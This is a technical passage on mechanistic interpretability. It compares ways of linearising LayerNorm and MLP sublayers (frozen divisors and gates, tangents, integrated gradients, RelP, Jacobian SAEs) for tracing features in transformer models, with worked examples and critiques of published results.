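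The assumption that $n$ is random fails. A feature tends to be active where its pulled-back vector points in roughly the same direction as the stream, and researchers choose those inputs as base points. In a one-layer model, the current token's embedding also makes up a large part of the stream, and all four traced features detect the current token. In a deeper and wider model, much of the stream is irrelevant to any one feature, so the vector for a token is likely to be closer to perpendicular to the stream as a whole.

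Large changes are still a problem in deeper models. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda tested gradient estimates on GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model, using sentences where the model must predict one of two names. The estimates were good for patches to single heads but bad for patches to the whole residual stream. Nanda had expected the estimates for stream patches near the last layer to be almost exact, because little more than LayerNorm and a linear map follows, but LayerNorm made them inaccurate. A whole-stream patch has a large part parallel to the stream, and the gradient assigns no effect to that part.

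### Why neither treatment always wins

An example without an MLP is enough to show how each treatment can fail. Suppose the stream has two dimensions, the score is $n \cdot x/|x|$ with $n = (1, 0)$, the token embedding is $(4, 0)$, and the attention output is $(1, 3)$. The stream is their sum, $(5, 3)$, which has length 5.83, so the score is $5/5.83 = 0.86$.

| | Token embedding | Attention output |
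|---|---|---|
| Attribution with LayerNorm frozen | 0.69 | 0.17 |
| Attribution with LayerNorm differentiated | 0.18 | −0.18 |
| True fall in the score after removal | 0.54 | −0.14 |

The attention output points slightly along $n$, so freezing the normalisation scale gives it a positive attribution. But most of the output points in other directions, which lengthens the residual stream vector, so normalisation shrinks the embedding's contribution. Removing the attention output therefore raises the score from 0.86 to 1. Differentiating through the normalisation accounts for this effect and correctly gives the attention output a negative attribution, with an error of 0.04.

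For the embedding, the frozen attribution is closer than the gradient to the effect of removing it. The stream already points mostly along $n$, so the score is near its maximum of 1 and small changes to the embedding have little effect. The gradient captures only the effect of small changes, but removing the whole embedding moves the stream far outside the region where the score is flat. The gradient therefore understates the effect of removal by a factor of three, while the frozen attribution overstates it by about a quarter.

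Something similar may have happened in the ablation tests. If attention mainly dilutes the signal from the word "is", freezing would give attention's output the wrong sign for the "it is" feature. If the embedding dominates the stream and the score is close to its limit, differentiating would understate the embedding's contribution. The team does not report the signs and sizes needed to check this. The curvature of the MLP also adds errors in both cases.

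The team recommends freezing mainly because the cosine similarities were higher for frozen vectors on all five words. These similarities measure how consistent the vector is across inputs, which is what matters when using one vector to describe a feature in general. Freezing also gave the better token list for "it is". But a consistent vector does not necessarily predict the effect of an ablation. Differentiating predicted ablation effects better for two features, freezing did better for two, and the fifth showed little difference.

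The choice also depends on the intervention. Zero ablation normally lets LayerNorm compute a new divisor. This can change the MLP's input a lot, because removing a large embedding leaves a short vector that LayerNorm scales up to full size. One can instead remove a component but hold the divisor at its recorded value. The frozen attribution is the linear estimate for this second kind of ablation, and it is exact in the two-dimensional example. Nanda considers a constant divisor justified if the model does not use LayerNorm's nonlinearity to compute anything meaningful, and "pretty broken" if it does. Nanda regards which of these is true as an open question.

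For predicting ordinary ablations, there is no need to linearise LayerNorm at all. With $n_{\text{MLP}}$ as the gradient of the raw score with respect to the normalised stream, the estimate for removing a component $c$ is

$$n_{\text{MLP}} \cdot \big(\text{LayerNorm}(x) - \text{LayerNorm}(x - c)\big).$$

This takes one extra normalisation per component and leaves the MLP's curvature as the only source of error. The estimates predict the effect of ablating each component, but they are not shares of the score because they no longer add up to a fixed total. Comparing them with the true effects would also show how much of the failure on the "it is" feature came from LayerNorm and how much from the MLP.

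## Other local linear maps, and tests in larger models

A linear approximation of an MLP sublayer replaces each neuron's activation function with a straight line, so it requires choosing one slope per neuron. The tangent linearisation uses the slope at the base point, but its attributions do not add up to the feature's score and often fail to predict the effect of removing a component. Freezing the gate gives slopes that make the attributions add up to the score, while averaging the gradient along a path gives slopes that make them match the effect of an intervention.

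### Holding the gate fixed

The definition $\text{GELU}(z) = z\,\Phi(z)$ can be read as the neuron's input multiplied by a gate between 0 and 1. The frozen-gate linearisation records each gate $\Phi(z_k)$ at the base point and treats it as a constant, much as freezing LayerNorm does with the divisor. Each neuron is then a linear function of its input with slope $\Phi(z_k)$, and the pulled-back vector becomes

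$$\tilde n = \sum_k r_k\, \Phi(z_k)\, u_k = W_{\text{in}}^\top \Gamma\, W_{\text{out}}^\top w ,$$

where the diagonal matrix $\Gamma$ contains the gates. The tangent's slope is $\Phi(z) + z\varphi(z)$, so the two slopes differ by $z\varphi(z)$. This is at most 0.24 in size, at $z = \pm 1$. For ReLU neurons there is no difference, because the gate is 0 or 1 and does not change with small changes to the input.

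Since $z_k \Phi(z_k)$ is exactly the neuron's output, the raw score at the base point is

$$g(x_0) = \tilde n \cdot x_0 + \sum_k r_k\, \Phi(z_k)\, b_k + w \cdot b_{\text{out}} .$$

The intercept here comes only from the biases, which one can list as separate components. The tangent's intercept also has a term from the curvature of GELU.

In the two-neuron example, the gates are 0.93 and 0.69, and $\tilde n$ is $(0.93, 1.38)$. The head receives $0.5 \times 0.93 + 1 \times 1.38 = 1.85$, and the embedding receives $1 \times 0.93 - 0.5 \times 1.38 = 0.24$. The two attributions add up to the raw score, 2.09.

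The frozen gate is less accurate than the tangent for small changes, because it isn't the derivative. At an input of 1, GELU has a slope of 1.08 but a gate of 0.84, so freezing the gate understates the effect of a small change by 22 per cent. The frozen gate can be more accurate for large changes. For example, removing the head lowers the score by 1.56, which the frozen gate overstates by 0.29 and the tangent by 0.74.

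The shape of the GELU curve explains both results. Since $\Phi(z) = \text{GELU}(z)/z$, the gate is the slope of the line from the origin to the neuron's point on the curve. It gives the exact effect of an intervention that sets the neuron's input to zero, and only approximates the effect of any other intervention.

### Approximate Direct Contribution in Othello-GPT

He, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability*, used the frozen gate to trace features in a small transformer that predicts legal moves in Othello. The model has six layers, a 128-dimensional residual stream and 1.2 million parameters. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the output of every attention and MLP sublayer. Their Approximate Direct Contribution (ADC) of an earlier feature is its activity times its virtual weight, $f_m\,(\tilde n \cdot d_m)$,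 computed with the frozen-gate vector instead of the tangent's.

In Othello, a move turns over any of the opponent's pieces that lie in a straight line between the new piece and another piece of the mover's colour. The model receives only the list of moves, so it has to work out which pieces have changed colour. For one randomly chosen game, He and colleagues began with the most active feature of the attention output in layer 2 (counting from 0), which describes the state of several neighbouring squares. Its three largest contributors were layer-1 MLP features at moves 6, 7 and 8. Together they supplied only a small share of its activity, but most of the other contributors had similar meanings.

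One of the three, L1M379, indicated that the latest move had flipped a piece to the mover's colour. Explaining this feature required tracing it through an MLP. The three earlier features with the largest ADC were all in the first attention sublayer's output and corresponded to the pieces played at moves 6, 7 and 8, which lay on one line in the order white, black, white. He and colleagues conclude that the MLP combines the three features as a logical "and".

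The attributions fit this account but do not establish it. A linear approximation gives each feature a share of a sum, and three features could all have large shares whether the MLP responds only when all three are present or when any one is. Removing them singly and in pairs would show which. The rules of the game make it plausible that all three are required, since two of the three pieces are not enough to determine a flip.

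He and colleagues also compared ADC with interventions. They took the three most active features of each of the six MLP sublayers on ten games, 180 in total. For each one, they listed the five most important earlier features, once by ADC and once by removing earlier features one at a time from the MLP's input. On average, the features on both lists made up 0.68 of those on either. Lists with four out of five features in common would score 0.67. With about 1,000 active features in each residual stream, overlap this high could not arise by chance.

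This test is closely relevant to feature tracing because it covers a single MLP and a single feature at its output. It does not show whether the contributions have the right size or whether the tangent would have done worse. All 180 features were also strongly active, which is the condition under which the tangent worked best in GELU-1L and GELU-2L.

ADC gives almost no credit to features that act by switching neurons off. Suppose a later feature gives a neuron a weight of −1, and an earlier feature lowers the neuron's input by 5, from 2 to −3. This raises the later feature's score by 1.96. But ADC credits the earlier feature with only 0.01, because the gate is nearly closed at −3. The tangent does no better, with a credit of −0.06.

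He and colleagues suspect a related problem in feature L4M319, where ADC gave most of the credit to the decoder biases of two autoencoders. They suggest that a neuron may be computing a logical "or" as $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - a - b)$. When $a$ and $b$ are both 1, the ReLU's input is −1, so its gate is closed and the constant 1 receives all the credit. Removing only one of them would not reveal its role either. They report that such failures were exceptions and that most MLP features had interpretable decompositions in which the biases mattered little.

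### Averaging the gradient along a path

Integrated gradients replace the gradient at one point with its average over a path. If an intervention changes an activation from $a$ to $a'$, and $q(a)$ is the measured quantity, the estimated effect is

$$(a' - a) \cdot \int_0^1 \nabla q\big(a + \alpha (a' - a)\big)\, d\alpha .$$

This equals $q(a') - q(a)$ exactly, by the fundamental theorem of calculus. A neuron's average slope is the slope of the straight line joining its old and new points on the GELU curve. In the two-neuron example, removing the head changes one neuron's input from 1.5 to 1 and the other's from 0.5 to −0.5. The average slopes are 1.12 and 0.50, so the head's credit is $1 \times 0.5 \times 1.12 + 2 \times 1 \times 0.50 = 1.56$, which equals the true effect.

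In practice, researchers replace the integral with a sum over a few points. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) uses ten, starting at the patched value and stopping one step short of the original. With ten such points, the estimate for the head would be 1.48, an error of about 5 per cent.

Integrated gradients are unnecessary for a single component and a single MLP, because running the sublayer once more without the component gives the exact answer and takes less compute than ten gradients. They save work when many components share the same run, as in the circuits that Marks and colleagues looked for. Marks and colleagues used autoencoders on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of Pythia-70M, each with 64 times as many features as the stream has dimensions. They wanted to find the effect of every active feature on the model's choice between verb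 forms such as "is" and "are" after phrases such as "The athlete that the managers like".

They found that the plain gradient accurately estimated the effects of most features and reconstruction errors. It underestimated effects in the first MLP's output and the early residual stream, where integrated gradients improved the estimates considerably. These are closest to the token embeddings, and exchanging one token for another changes them a lot, as it does in de-embedding.

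The resulting circuits needed fewer than 100 features and error terms to account for most of the model's performance, while circuits made of neurons needed about 1,500 neurons to account for half. Marks and colleagues measured this by replacing everything outside the circuit with its average value. In one circuit, embedding and MLP features detected whether the subject was singular or plural, and other features detected the start of a relative clause and carried the subject's number past the clause.

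For connections between features, however, they went back to the plain gradient. The effect of an earlier feature $u$ through a later feature $d$ is estimated as

$$\frac{\partial q}{\partial d}\; \frac{\partial d}{\partial u}\; (u' - u) ,$$

with both derivatives taken at the original input. When $d$ is a feature on an MLP's output and $u$ is in the residual stream just before that MLP, $\partial d/\partial u$ is the virtual weight from the tangent linearisation. So the part of their method closest to feature tracing does not use the more accurate approximation, and the circuits' performance is not a test of the individual connections.

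### Adding up and predicting an intervention

The three approximations answer different questions about the two-neuron example:

| | Head | Embedding | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tangent | 2.30 | 0.26 | 2.56 |
| Frozen gate | 1.85 | 0.24 | 2.09 |
| Gradient averaged along each component's own removal | 1.56 | 0.06 | 1.62 |
| True fall in the score when removed alone | 1.56 | 0.06 | 1.62 |

Removing both components lowers the score by the full 2.09, but the effects of removing each one alone add up to only 1.62. Because of the neurons' curvature, no method's attributions can both predict the separate removals and add up to the score here. A decomposition that adds up to the score is easier to read as a set of shares, but this is no evidence that the shares predict the effects of removals.

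The frozen gate is a special case of integrated gradients. If the path starts with every neuron's input at zero and scales up all the components, including the biases, in fixed proportion, then each neuron's average slope along the path is $\text{GELU}(z)/z$, which is its gate. So the 1.85 for the head is its share of a joint change rather than the effect of removing it.

Researchers can use one run of integrated gradients to assign credit to many features. If they move all of a layer's features from their original to their patched values at the same time, the credits add up to the effect of changing all the features together, but each feature's credit may differ from the effect of changing that feature alone.

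A joint path can be useful for that reason. In the "or" example, raising $a$ and $b$ together from 0 to 1 while keeping the constant fixed gives each a credit of 0.5, because the output responds to them only during the first half of the path. The frozen gate, the tangent and separate removals all give them zero credit. Choosing a path means choosing a comparison, as does choosing the replacement value in an ablation.

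### Tests against patching in larger models

Most tests of these approximations in larger models linearise the whole path from a component to the model's output. That path can include many attention patterns, LayerNorms and MLPs, while tracing a feature back through its own sublayer involves one MLP and perhaps one LayerNorm. Even a score for "MLP outputs" does not measure how well a linear approximation fits that MLP, because the gradient runs back from the model's output and stops before the MLP's neurons. These tests can therefore give poor results for reasons that do not arise when tracing a single feature, and good results do not guarantee that a trace is accurate.

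Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) ran an early test in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*. They applied attribution patching to the connections between components, which they called edge attribution patching, and compared its scores with the effects of real patches on a task where the model completes the documentation of a Python function. The scores explained only 27 per cent of the variance ($R^2 = 0.27$), and the line of best fit had a slope of 0.531. Syed and colleagues took the slope to mean that attribution patching overestimated effects by about a factor of two. But the model was a four-layer transformer without MLPs, so none of the error came from linearising neurons.

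The inaccurate scores were still useful for finding circuits. On two of three tasks, they were better than a slower method based on real patches at recovering the connections that earlier researchers had identified. Separating important from unimportant connections requires much less accuracy than predicting the size of each effect.

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) tested the frozen gate in *RelP* as part of a method they call relevance patching. Like attribution patching, it multiplies the change in a component's activation by a coefficient, but the coefficient comes from layer-wise relevance propagation. That older attribution method passes a score backwards through a network, using rules designed to preserve the score's total. One of these, the "identity rule" for GELU, is the same as the frozen gate. RelP takes about as much computation as attribution patching.

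The task was indirect object identification, in which the model completes a sentence such as "Then, Anna and Tom went to the shop. Anna gave a book to" with the name of the recipient. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used 100 pairs of prompts with the two names exchanged. They computed the correlation of each method's scores with the effects of real patches:

| Model | MLP outputs, attribution patching | MLP outputs, RelP | Residual stream, attribution patching | Residual stream, RelP |
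|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.195 | 0.992 | 0.753 | 0.968 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.551 | 0.993 | 0.671 | 0.884 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.006 | 0.956 | 0.740 | 0.853 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.507 | 0.967 | 0.728 | 0.898 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.501 | 0.948 | 0.695 | 0.874 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.717 | 0.981 | 0.684 | 0.922 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 | 0.622 | 0.230 | 0.549 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.910 | 0.952 | 0.391 | 0.769 |

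For attention outputs, attribution patching already had correlations of 0.88 or more in six of the eight models, so RelP had less room to improve on it. RelP's correlation was much higher in GPT-2 Large (0.965 against 0.461) and slightly lower in GPT-2 Small (0.962 against 0.979).

The improvement for MLP outputs is large in most of the models, but it isn't clear how much comes from freezing the gates. RelP also freezes LayerNorm, which can make a big difference by itself. The published comparison doesn't test either change alone, which would separate their effects. The results also come from a single task with short, uniform sentences. The largest model tested, Qwen2-7B, had the lowest RelP correlation in every category, while the much smaller Qwen2-0.5B did well, so the high correlations may not hold at larger scales.

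A few extreme values can also dominate a correlation. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues report that attribution patching does badly at the first MLP in GPT-2 Small. Nanda had described this sublayer as an extension of the token embedding and found linear approximations there unstable. This agrees with what Marks and colleagues found in Pythia-70M.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues then used RelP to find circuits of SAE features in Pythia-70M, using the autoencoders and three of the sentence types from *Sparse Feature Circuits*. These circuits preserved about as much of the model's performance as those found with ten-step integrated gradients, and finding them took a fraction of the computation. RelP did somewhat better than integrated gradients for circuits of neurons, and for circuits of features that left out the reconstruction errors of attention and MLP sublayers.

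This comparison is weaker evidence for RelP than the correlations. The evaluation left out the first third of the model, because early features respond to particular words that may not occur in the test sentences. That third contains the first MLP and the early residual stream, where the plain gradient had failed. In the remaining layers the plain gradient was accurate, so it might have produced equally good circuits, but Rezaei Jafari and colleagues did not include it in the comparison.

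The plain gradient's accuracy can vary widely between models. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, studied two models that control a robot arm from camera images and a written instruction. They altered the instructions, for example by swapping "left" and "right", patched the residual stream after the attention sublayers of the part of the model that generates movements, and measured the error of the predicted movement. The correlation between attribution patching's estimates and the effects of real patches was 0.946 in GR00T N1.7, but only 0.089 in π0.5.

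In π0.5, the gradient's predictions were worst for changes of direction. In several layers it predicted an effect close to zero where patching had a strongly negative effect. But leaving these changes out raised the correlation only to 0.097. Wulff and Cangelosi suggest that the response may saturate or have a threshold, and that nonlinear effects build up over many layers.

The choice of metric may also contribute. The error is a squared distance, so its gradient is small when the prediction is good, even if a large change to the activations would make the prediction much worse. Syed and colleagues avoided one common metric because its gradient is zero on the unmodified input. Feature tracing does not have this problem, because a feature's raw score has no built-in minimum where the gradient must vanish.

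Two findings do carry over. The accuracy of a gradient in one model is little evidence of its accuracy in another, and large changes near the embeddings are a common cause of error. A trace in a new model therefore needs to be compared with interventions in that model, which takes little compute for a single MLP.

### Gated MLPs

Many recent language models, including the Qwen2 and Gemma2 models above, use MLPs in which each neuron multiplies two linear functions of the input:

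$$\text{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{out}}\big(\sigma(W_{\text{gate}}\, x) \odot W_{\text{up}}\, x\big) .$$

The activation function $\sigma$ is GELU or the similar function SiLU, which multiplies its input by the logistic function of that input. Freezing the inner gate of $\sigma$ is not enough to make this sublayer linear. If $p$ and $v$ are the two linear functions for one neuron and $s$ is the frozen inner gate, the output is $s\,p\,v$, which still contains the product of $p$ and $v$.

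Multiplying the gradient of this product by the inputs counts the output twice. If $p = 2$, $v = 3$ and $s = 0.88$, the output is 5.28. The method attributes 5.28 to the components through $p$ and another 5.28 through $v$, for a total of 10.57 (from unrounded figures). RelP's "half rule" therefore halves both, so that the attributions add up to the output.

The half rule involves the same compromise as the frozen gate. Suppose a component supplies a fraction $t$ of both $p$ and $v$. With $s$ held fixed, removing it lowers the output by a fraction $2t - t^2$. The half rule predicts $t$, and the unhalved gradient predicts $2t$. If the component supplies everything, the half rule is exact and the unhalved gradient predicts twice the true fall. If it supplies a tenth, the true fall is 19 per cent, while the unhalved gradient predicts 20 per cent and the half rule 10 per cent.

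When one feature is traced through one gated MLP, the halving affects all components equally and does not change their order. Over several layers it does change the order, because a path through three gated MLPs is reduced by a factor of eight relative to a path that bypasses them. This happens even for small changes, where the unhalved gradient would be accurate.

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) used RelP with the half rule on five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, each with 2 to 4 billion parameters. They compared it with a version of edge attribution patching that averages the gradient over five points between two inputs. The six tasks included addition, logical expressions, indirect object identification and multiple-choice science questions.

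The two methods often disagreed. Their scores for attention heads and MLP sublayers on the same example had an average rank correlation of 0.36. Li and Subramani also built a circuit for each method and task from the components that scored in the top tenth on at least half of the examples. The two methods' circuits for the same task shared only 23 per cent of the components that appeared in either. For circuits of individual neurons, the figure was 16 per cent. The integrated-gradient circuits of two different tasks overlapped more, at 56 per cent.

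If two rankings each had a correlation of 0.95 with a third, their correlation with each other would be at least 0.80. The two methods' rankings therefore cannot both have a correlation of 0.95 with the ranking from the same patch. The methods may disagree partly because they approximate different changes. Li and Subramani took RelP's coefficients at the altered input, so its scores estimate the effect of patching original activations into the altered run. The other method averages over the path between the two inputs, along which every component changes at once.

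They did not compare the scores with the effects of patching single components, so their results do not show which method is more accurate. They removed whole circuits and compared the loss of accuracy with the loss from removing the same number and type of randomly chosen components. On average, the extra loss from removing the circuit was 56 per cent of the original accuracy for integrated gradients and 11 per cent for RelP.

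But in Gemma 2 2B, the tenth of components that integrated gradients ranked highest were almost all MLP sublayers. For addition, they included about 24 of the model's 26 MLP sublayers, and removing nearly all of these would probably ruin performance on any task. For circuits of neurons, the two methods' losses were almost the same, at 49 and 50 per cent. The half rule also remains untested, because none of these comparisons changes it while keeping RelP's other rules fixed.

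## How linear and how sparse the connections between features are

The GELU-2L trace found 512 first-layer features with unusually large virtual weights, but it covered only one second-layer feature. Other researchers have examined whole dictionaries at once to test whether one fixed linear map can replace an MLP sublayer and how many connections between features a model needs.

### One linear map for each layer

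The tangent linearisation gives a different matrix for every token. A single matrix that predicts a sublayer's output features from its input features on all text would be much simpler. An informal study of Pythia-70M tried to find such matrices by regression. It used one SAE on the residual stream before each MLP and another on the MLP's output. For each MLP, it fitted a matrix $W$ by gradient descent so that $t \approx Ws$, where $s$ and $t$ are the activities of the input and output features at a token.

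The author also fitted a small network with a hidden layer, $t \approx W_2\,\text{ReLU}(W_1 s)$, and its average error was lower. To see which features needed the hidden layer, the author compared the two fits feature by feature, after adjusting for the typical size of each layer's activations. A feature counted as linear if the hidden layer reduced its error by less than 0.001:

| Layer | Features counted as linear |
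|---|---|
| 1 | 78% |
| 2 | 96% |
| 3 | 97% |
| 4 | 98% |
| 5 | 99.1% |

Layer 5 has the highest share of linear features, yet it was one of the two layers where the linear fit did worst on average compared with the small network. A single feature seems to explain this. The small network's hidden layer reduced that feature's error by 1.56, while the next largest reduction was 0.012. Among the five worst-fitted features in each of layers 1 to 4, half were extremely active on the first few tokens of a text and on its first full stop or line break.

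The author described the threshold of 0.001 as somewhat arbitrary. The author suggested that a better one might come from measuring how much noise can be added to a layer's activations before the model's predictions get worse.

A feature can also pass this test without being linear. The test measures the gap between two fits, so a feature that neither fit predicts well can have a small gap and count as linear. Rare features also pass more easily if the error is averaged over all tokens. Suppose a feature is active on one token in 10,000, and the linear fit is off by 2 on those tokens and exact on the rest. Its mean squared error is 0.0004, so the feature passes even if the small network predicts it perfectly.

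One commenter asked what the difference in loss measured and whether the author had computed it on held-out text. They also asked how many features were active per token and how well the model predicted text when it ran with the fitted map. Without such figures, 99.1 per cent does not mean that 99.1 per cent of what the MLP computes is linear. Another commenter was unsure which spaces $W$ maps between.

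A regression can also succeed by exploiting correlations in the text. The author fitted the same kind of map across attention sublayers, using only input features at the current position, and it still predicted many of the output features. Attention heads bring in information from other positions, which the map was not given, so it must have relied on features at the current position that tend to occur alongside that information. The MLP fits could rely on similar correlations, and the author acknowledged that the results were correlational.

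Adding an L1 penalty to $W$ gave short formulas for some of the features that had passed. One output feature in layer 1 was approximately

$$0.26 \times \text{“former”} + 0.23 \times \text{“old”} + 0.10 \times \text{“young”},$$

where each word stands for an input feature active on it. Another was 0.68 times a feature for "said" minus 0.21 times a feature for "said" after a quotation, which leaves it active on "said" where no quotation comes before. These formulas are much easier to read than a list of 512 virtual weights. But an L1 penalty tends to keep one of several correlated inputs and drop the rest, so a short formula does not show that the MLP itself uses only those inputs.

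### Training dictionaries to have few connections

Regression takes the two dictionaries as given. Farnik and colleagues instead train the two SAEs around an MLP at the same time, and reward the pair for having few connections between them. They call these Jacobian SAEs. The function from input features to output features is

$$f_s = e_{\text{out}} \circ \text{MLP} \circ d_{\text{in}} \circ \tau_k .$$

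From right to left, $\tau_k$ keeps the $k$ most active input features, $d_{\text{in}}$ decodes them into an input for the MLP, and $e_{\text{out}}$ encodes the MLP's output. The Jacobian $J$ of this function holds the derivative of every output feature with respect to every input feature. Training minimises

$$\text{MSE}(x, \hat x) + \text{MSE}(y, \hat y) + \frac{\lambda}{k^2} \sum_{i,j} |J_{ij}| ,$$

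where $\hat x$ and $\hat y$ are the reconstructions of the MLP's input $x$ and output $y$. With $\lambda = 0$ the result is two ordinary SAEs.

The step $\tau_k$ sets the derivative with respect to every inactive feature to zero, so the short formula for active features covers every non-zero entry of $J$. On Pythia-70M, training a pair of SAEs with the penalty took 72 minutes and training one ordinary SAE took 33, so the penalty added only about 9 per cent to the time needed to train two SAEs.

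Restricting $J$ in this way also means that the penalty does not apply to pairs of features that are not active on the same token. A Jacobian SAE could therefore have only a few strong connections on each token and still produce a broad histogram of virtual weights like the one from GELU-2L.

On layer 15 of Pythia-410M, Farnik and colleagues found far fewer large derivatives between Jacobian SAEs than between ordinary ones. An L1 penalty could also do this by shrinking every derivative by the same factor, which would not make the connections sparser. To rule this out, they compared different norms of $J$ on Pythia-70M. The norms that depend on all the entries fell, while those that depend mainly on the largest entries stayed roughly the same.

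The derivative had an average size of 0.0007 for the median pair of features in the Pythia-410M layer and 0.40 for one of the strongest pairs. Both features in that strong pair are active on tokens like "didn" and "couldn", just before the ending `'t`. The input feature already detects the same thing as the output feature, so this connection does not show the MLP building a new feature out of simpler ones. Farnik and colleagues consider such pairs subtle to interpret properly and leave the problem to later work.

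At moderate penalties ($\lambda$ around 0.5 for Pythia-410M and 1 for Pythia-70M), replacing activations with their reconstructions harmed the model's predictions only slightly more than it did with ordinary SAEs. Larger penalties made the reconstructions clearly worse, almost entirely in the output SAE. Automated interpretability scores, which measure how well a language model can predict a feature's activity from a written description, were about the same for both kinds of SAE.

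### Straight lines whose slopes change

To test whether the derivatives predict larger changes, Farnik and colleagues picked random pairs of active features and varied the input feature from zero to at least 5, about twice its median activity of 2.5. They held all other input features at their values on that token. Of 10,000 curves, 88 per cent were straight lines. Another 10 per cent were flat up to a threshold and then straight, sometimes with a jump at the threshold, and 2 per cent had other shapes.

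They also subtracted 1 from the input feature in 10 million cases. In 97.7 per cent of these, the output feature changed by almost exactly the amount the derivative predicted. Most of the exceptions were output features that dropped suddenly to zero. These drops must come from the output SAE, which keeps only the 32 most active features and sets the others to zero. The MLP cannot cause them because GELU is smooth. Tracing the raw score avoids this problem.

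These percentages give every pair equal weight, and most pairs have a derivative close to zero. A nearly flat curve is easy to classify as straight, and predicting almost no change for it is usually correct. The share of straight lines among the strongest connections would be more informative. The percentages come from Jacobian SAEs, and the share of straight lines was noticeably lower for ordinary SAEs.

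Even if every curve were perfectly straight, the map from input features to output features could still differ from token to token. Suppose a neuron's input is $0.2a + b$, where $a$ is the activity of the feature being varied and $b$ is the combined contribution of everything else. Raising $a$ from 0 to 5 has these effects:

| Contribution of everything else | Neuron's output at $a = 0$ | Neuron's output at $a = 5$ | Average slope |
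|---|---|---|---|
| $b = 3$ | 3.00 | 4.00 | 0.20 |
| $b = -4$ | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Both curves are almost straight, so the neuron would pass the linearity test on both tokens, even though the connection exists on only one of them. The test shows that a derivative taken at a token describes larger changes to one feature at that token. It does not show that one matrix works for all tokens, which the Pythia-70M regressions assumed.

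Varying one feature at a time also does not show what happens when several features change together. For a combined change $\delta = \sum_j s_j d_j$, the curvature error of each neuron depends on $(u_k \cdot \delta)^2$. With 32 active features, expanding this square gives 32 terms for single features and 496 for pairs. Single-feature tests cover only the first 32 terms, so removing many features at once can produce an error that does not appear when any one of them is removed alone.

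Some figures in an appendix of *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* indicate how much the derivatives vary in real text. For each pair of features, Farnik and colleagues computed the standard deviation and the average size of the derivative over all tokens where both were active. The medians over pairs were:

| Model and layer | Tokens per pair | Standard deviation | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, layer 3 | 3 | 0.0022 | 0.0087 |
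| Pythia-160M, layer 7 | 2 | 0.0011 | 0.0045 |
| Pythia-410M, layer 15 | 6 | 0.0003 | 0.0007 |

The typical variation is therefore between a quarter and two fifths of the derivative's size. This moderate variation fits the finding that gradients in GELU-2L were fairly similar among strongly activating examples. However, half of the feature pairs were active together on only a handful of tokens, too few to estimate a standard deviation well. Both features are also active on all of these tokens, so the tokens are likely to resemble each other more than random tokens would.

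### How many connections a model can lose

A small derivative can still matter to the model's predictions, and a large one can be irrelevant. Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues (2025), in *SCALAR*, introduced a benchmark that measures sparsity by removing connections and observing the damage. For a pair of SAEs at two points in a model, it works as follows:

1. Score each connection by integrated gradients on a sample of text, and rank all the connections.
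2. Keep the top $n$ connections. To compute each later feature, set every earlier feature not connected to it to zero, run the part of the model in between, and read off the later feature.
3. Measure how far the model's predictions move from the original ones, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence.
4. Repeat for many values of $n$ and take the area under the resulting curve. A low score means that the model predicts well with few connections.

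Most of the tests used a four-layer model with 216,000 parameters, trained to predict the text of Shakespeare's plays character by character. Each of its SAEs had 512 features, of which at most ten were active at a time. Fillingham and colleagues trained Jacobian SAEs with twelve penalties at each MLP and kept the one with the best score.

| Layer | Improvement of Jacobian SAEs over ordinary ones |
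|---|---|
| 0 | −602% |
| 1 | 24.5% |
| 2 | 9.6% |
| 3 | −14.1% |

The result for layer 0 matters little, despite looking dramatic, because both scores there were tiny. Fillingham and colleagues report an overall improvement of 8.5 per cent, which they say they obtained by summing the scores of all layers, but summing the layer scores in their appendix gives only about 1 per cent. Either way, the gain is small, even though choosing the penalty by the benchmark score favoured the Jacobian SAEs.

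Fillingham and colleagues also propose Staircase SAEs, in which each layer's dictionary contains all the features of earlier layers plus some new ones. A feature that persists in the residual stream can keep its place in the dictionary instead of reappearing in each layer as several slightly different features. Across whole transformer blocks, Staircase SAEs scored 29 per cent worse than ordinary ones, but 63 per cent better when the scores were divided by the number of possible connections.

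The division makes a large difference because bigger dictionaries have more possible connections. At the last block, the Staircase dictionaries had 20 times as many as the ordinary ones. Their raw score was 2.3 times as high, which is worse, but their divided score was 89 per cent lower than that of the ordinary dictionaries. Someone reading a circuit cares how many connections matter, and adding thousands of unused ones does not make the circuit simpler. The 38.7 per cent improvement that Fillingham and colleagues report for GPT-2 Small also uses the divided score.

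### Feature connections in GPT-2 Small

Having few connections helps only if people can understand them. Another small research group tried to explain individual predictions of GPT-2 Small by replicating the gradient method of Marks and colleagues, with autoencoders on its sublayers. They scored each feature by its activity times the gradient of the prediction loss, kept the highest-scoring features at every sublayer, and computed the connections between them. Where one feature could affect another both directly and through a feature in between, they subtracted the indirect effect.

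They reported on five prompts, including "Copyright (C" and "Make America Great". For each one, they looked at the most important feature just before the output. They argued that if the explanation was any good, this feature should at least favour the token the model predicted. It did so for only two prompts, where the predicted tokens were a closing bracket and the word "question". For "The biggest name in basketball is Michael", the top feature promoted various surnames that follow "Michael", although the model gave "Jordan" a probability of 81 per cent.

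The connections into the two successful features did not help explain the model's predictions. Each feature had three strong inputs from earlier sublayers, two with no clear meaning and one that promoted casual exclamations. The exclamation feature and one of the unclear features were the same for both prompts, so they can hardly explain why the model predicted a bracket in one case and "question" in the other.

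The scoring method may partly explain the shared inputs. Multiplying activity by gradient compares each feature's activity with zero, so a feature that is strongly active on almost any text can score highly everywhere. Marks and colleagues compared each sentence with a similar one that required a different answer, so features that are equally active on both cancel out. Repeating the GPT-2 Small analysis with such pairs would show whether the shared inputs disappear.

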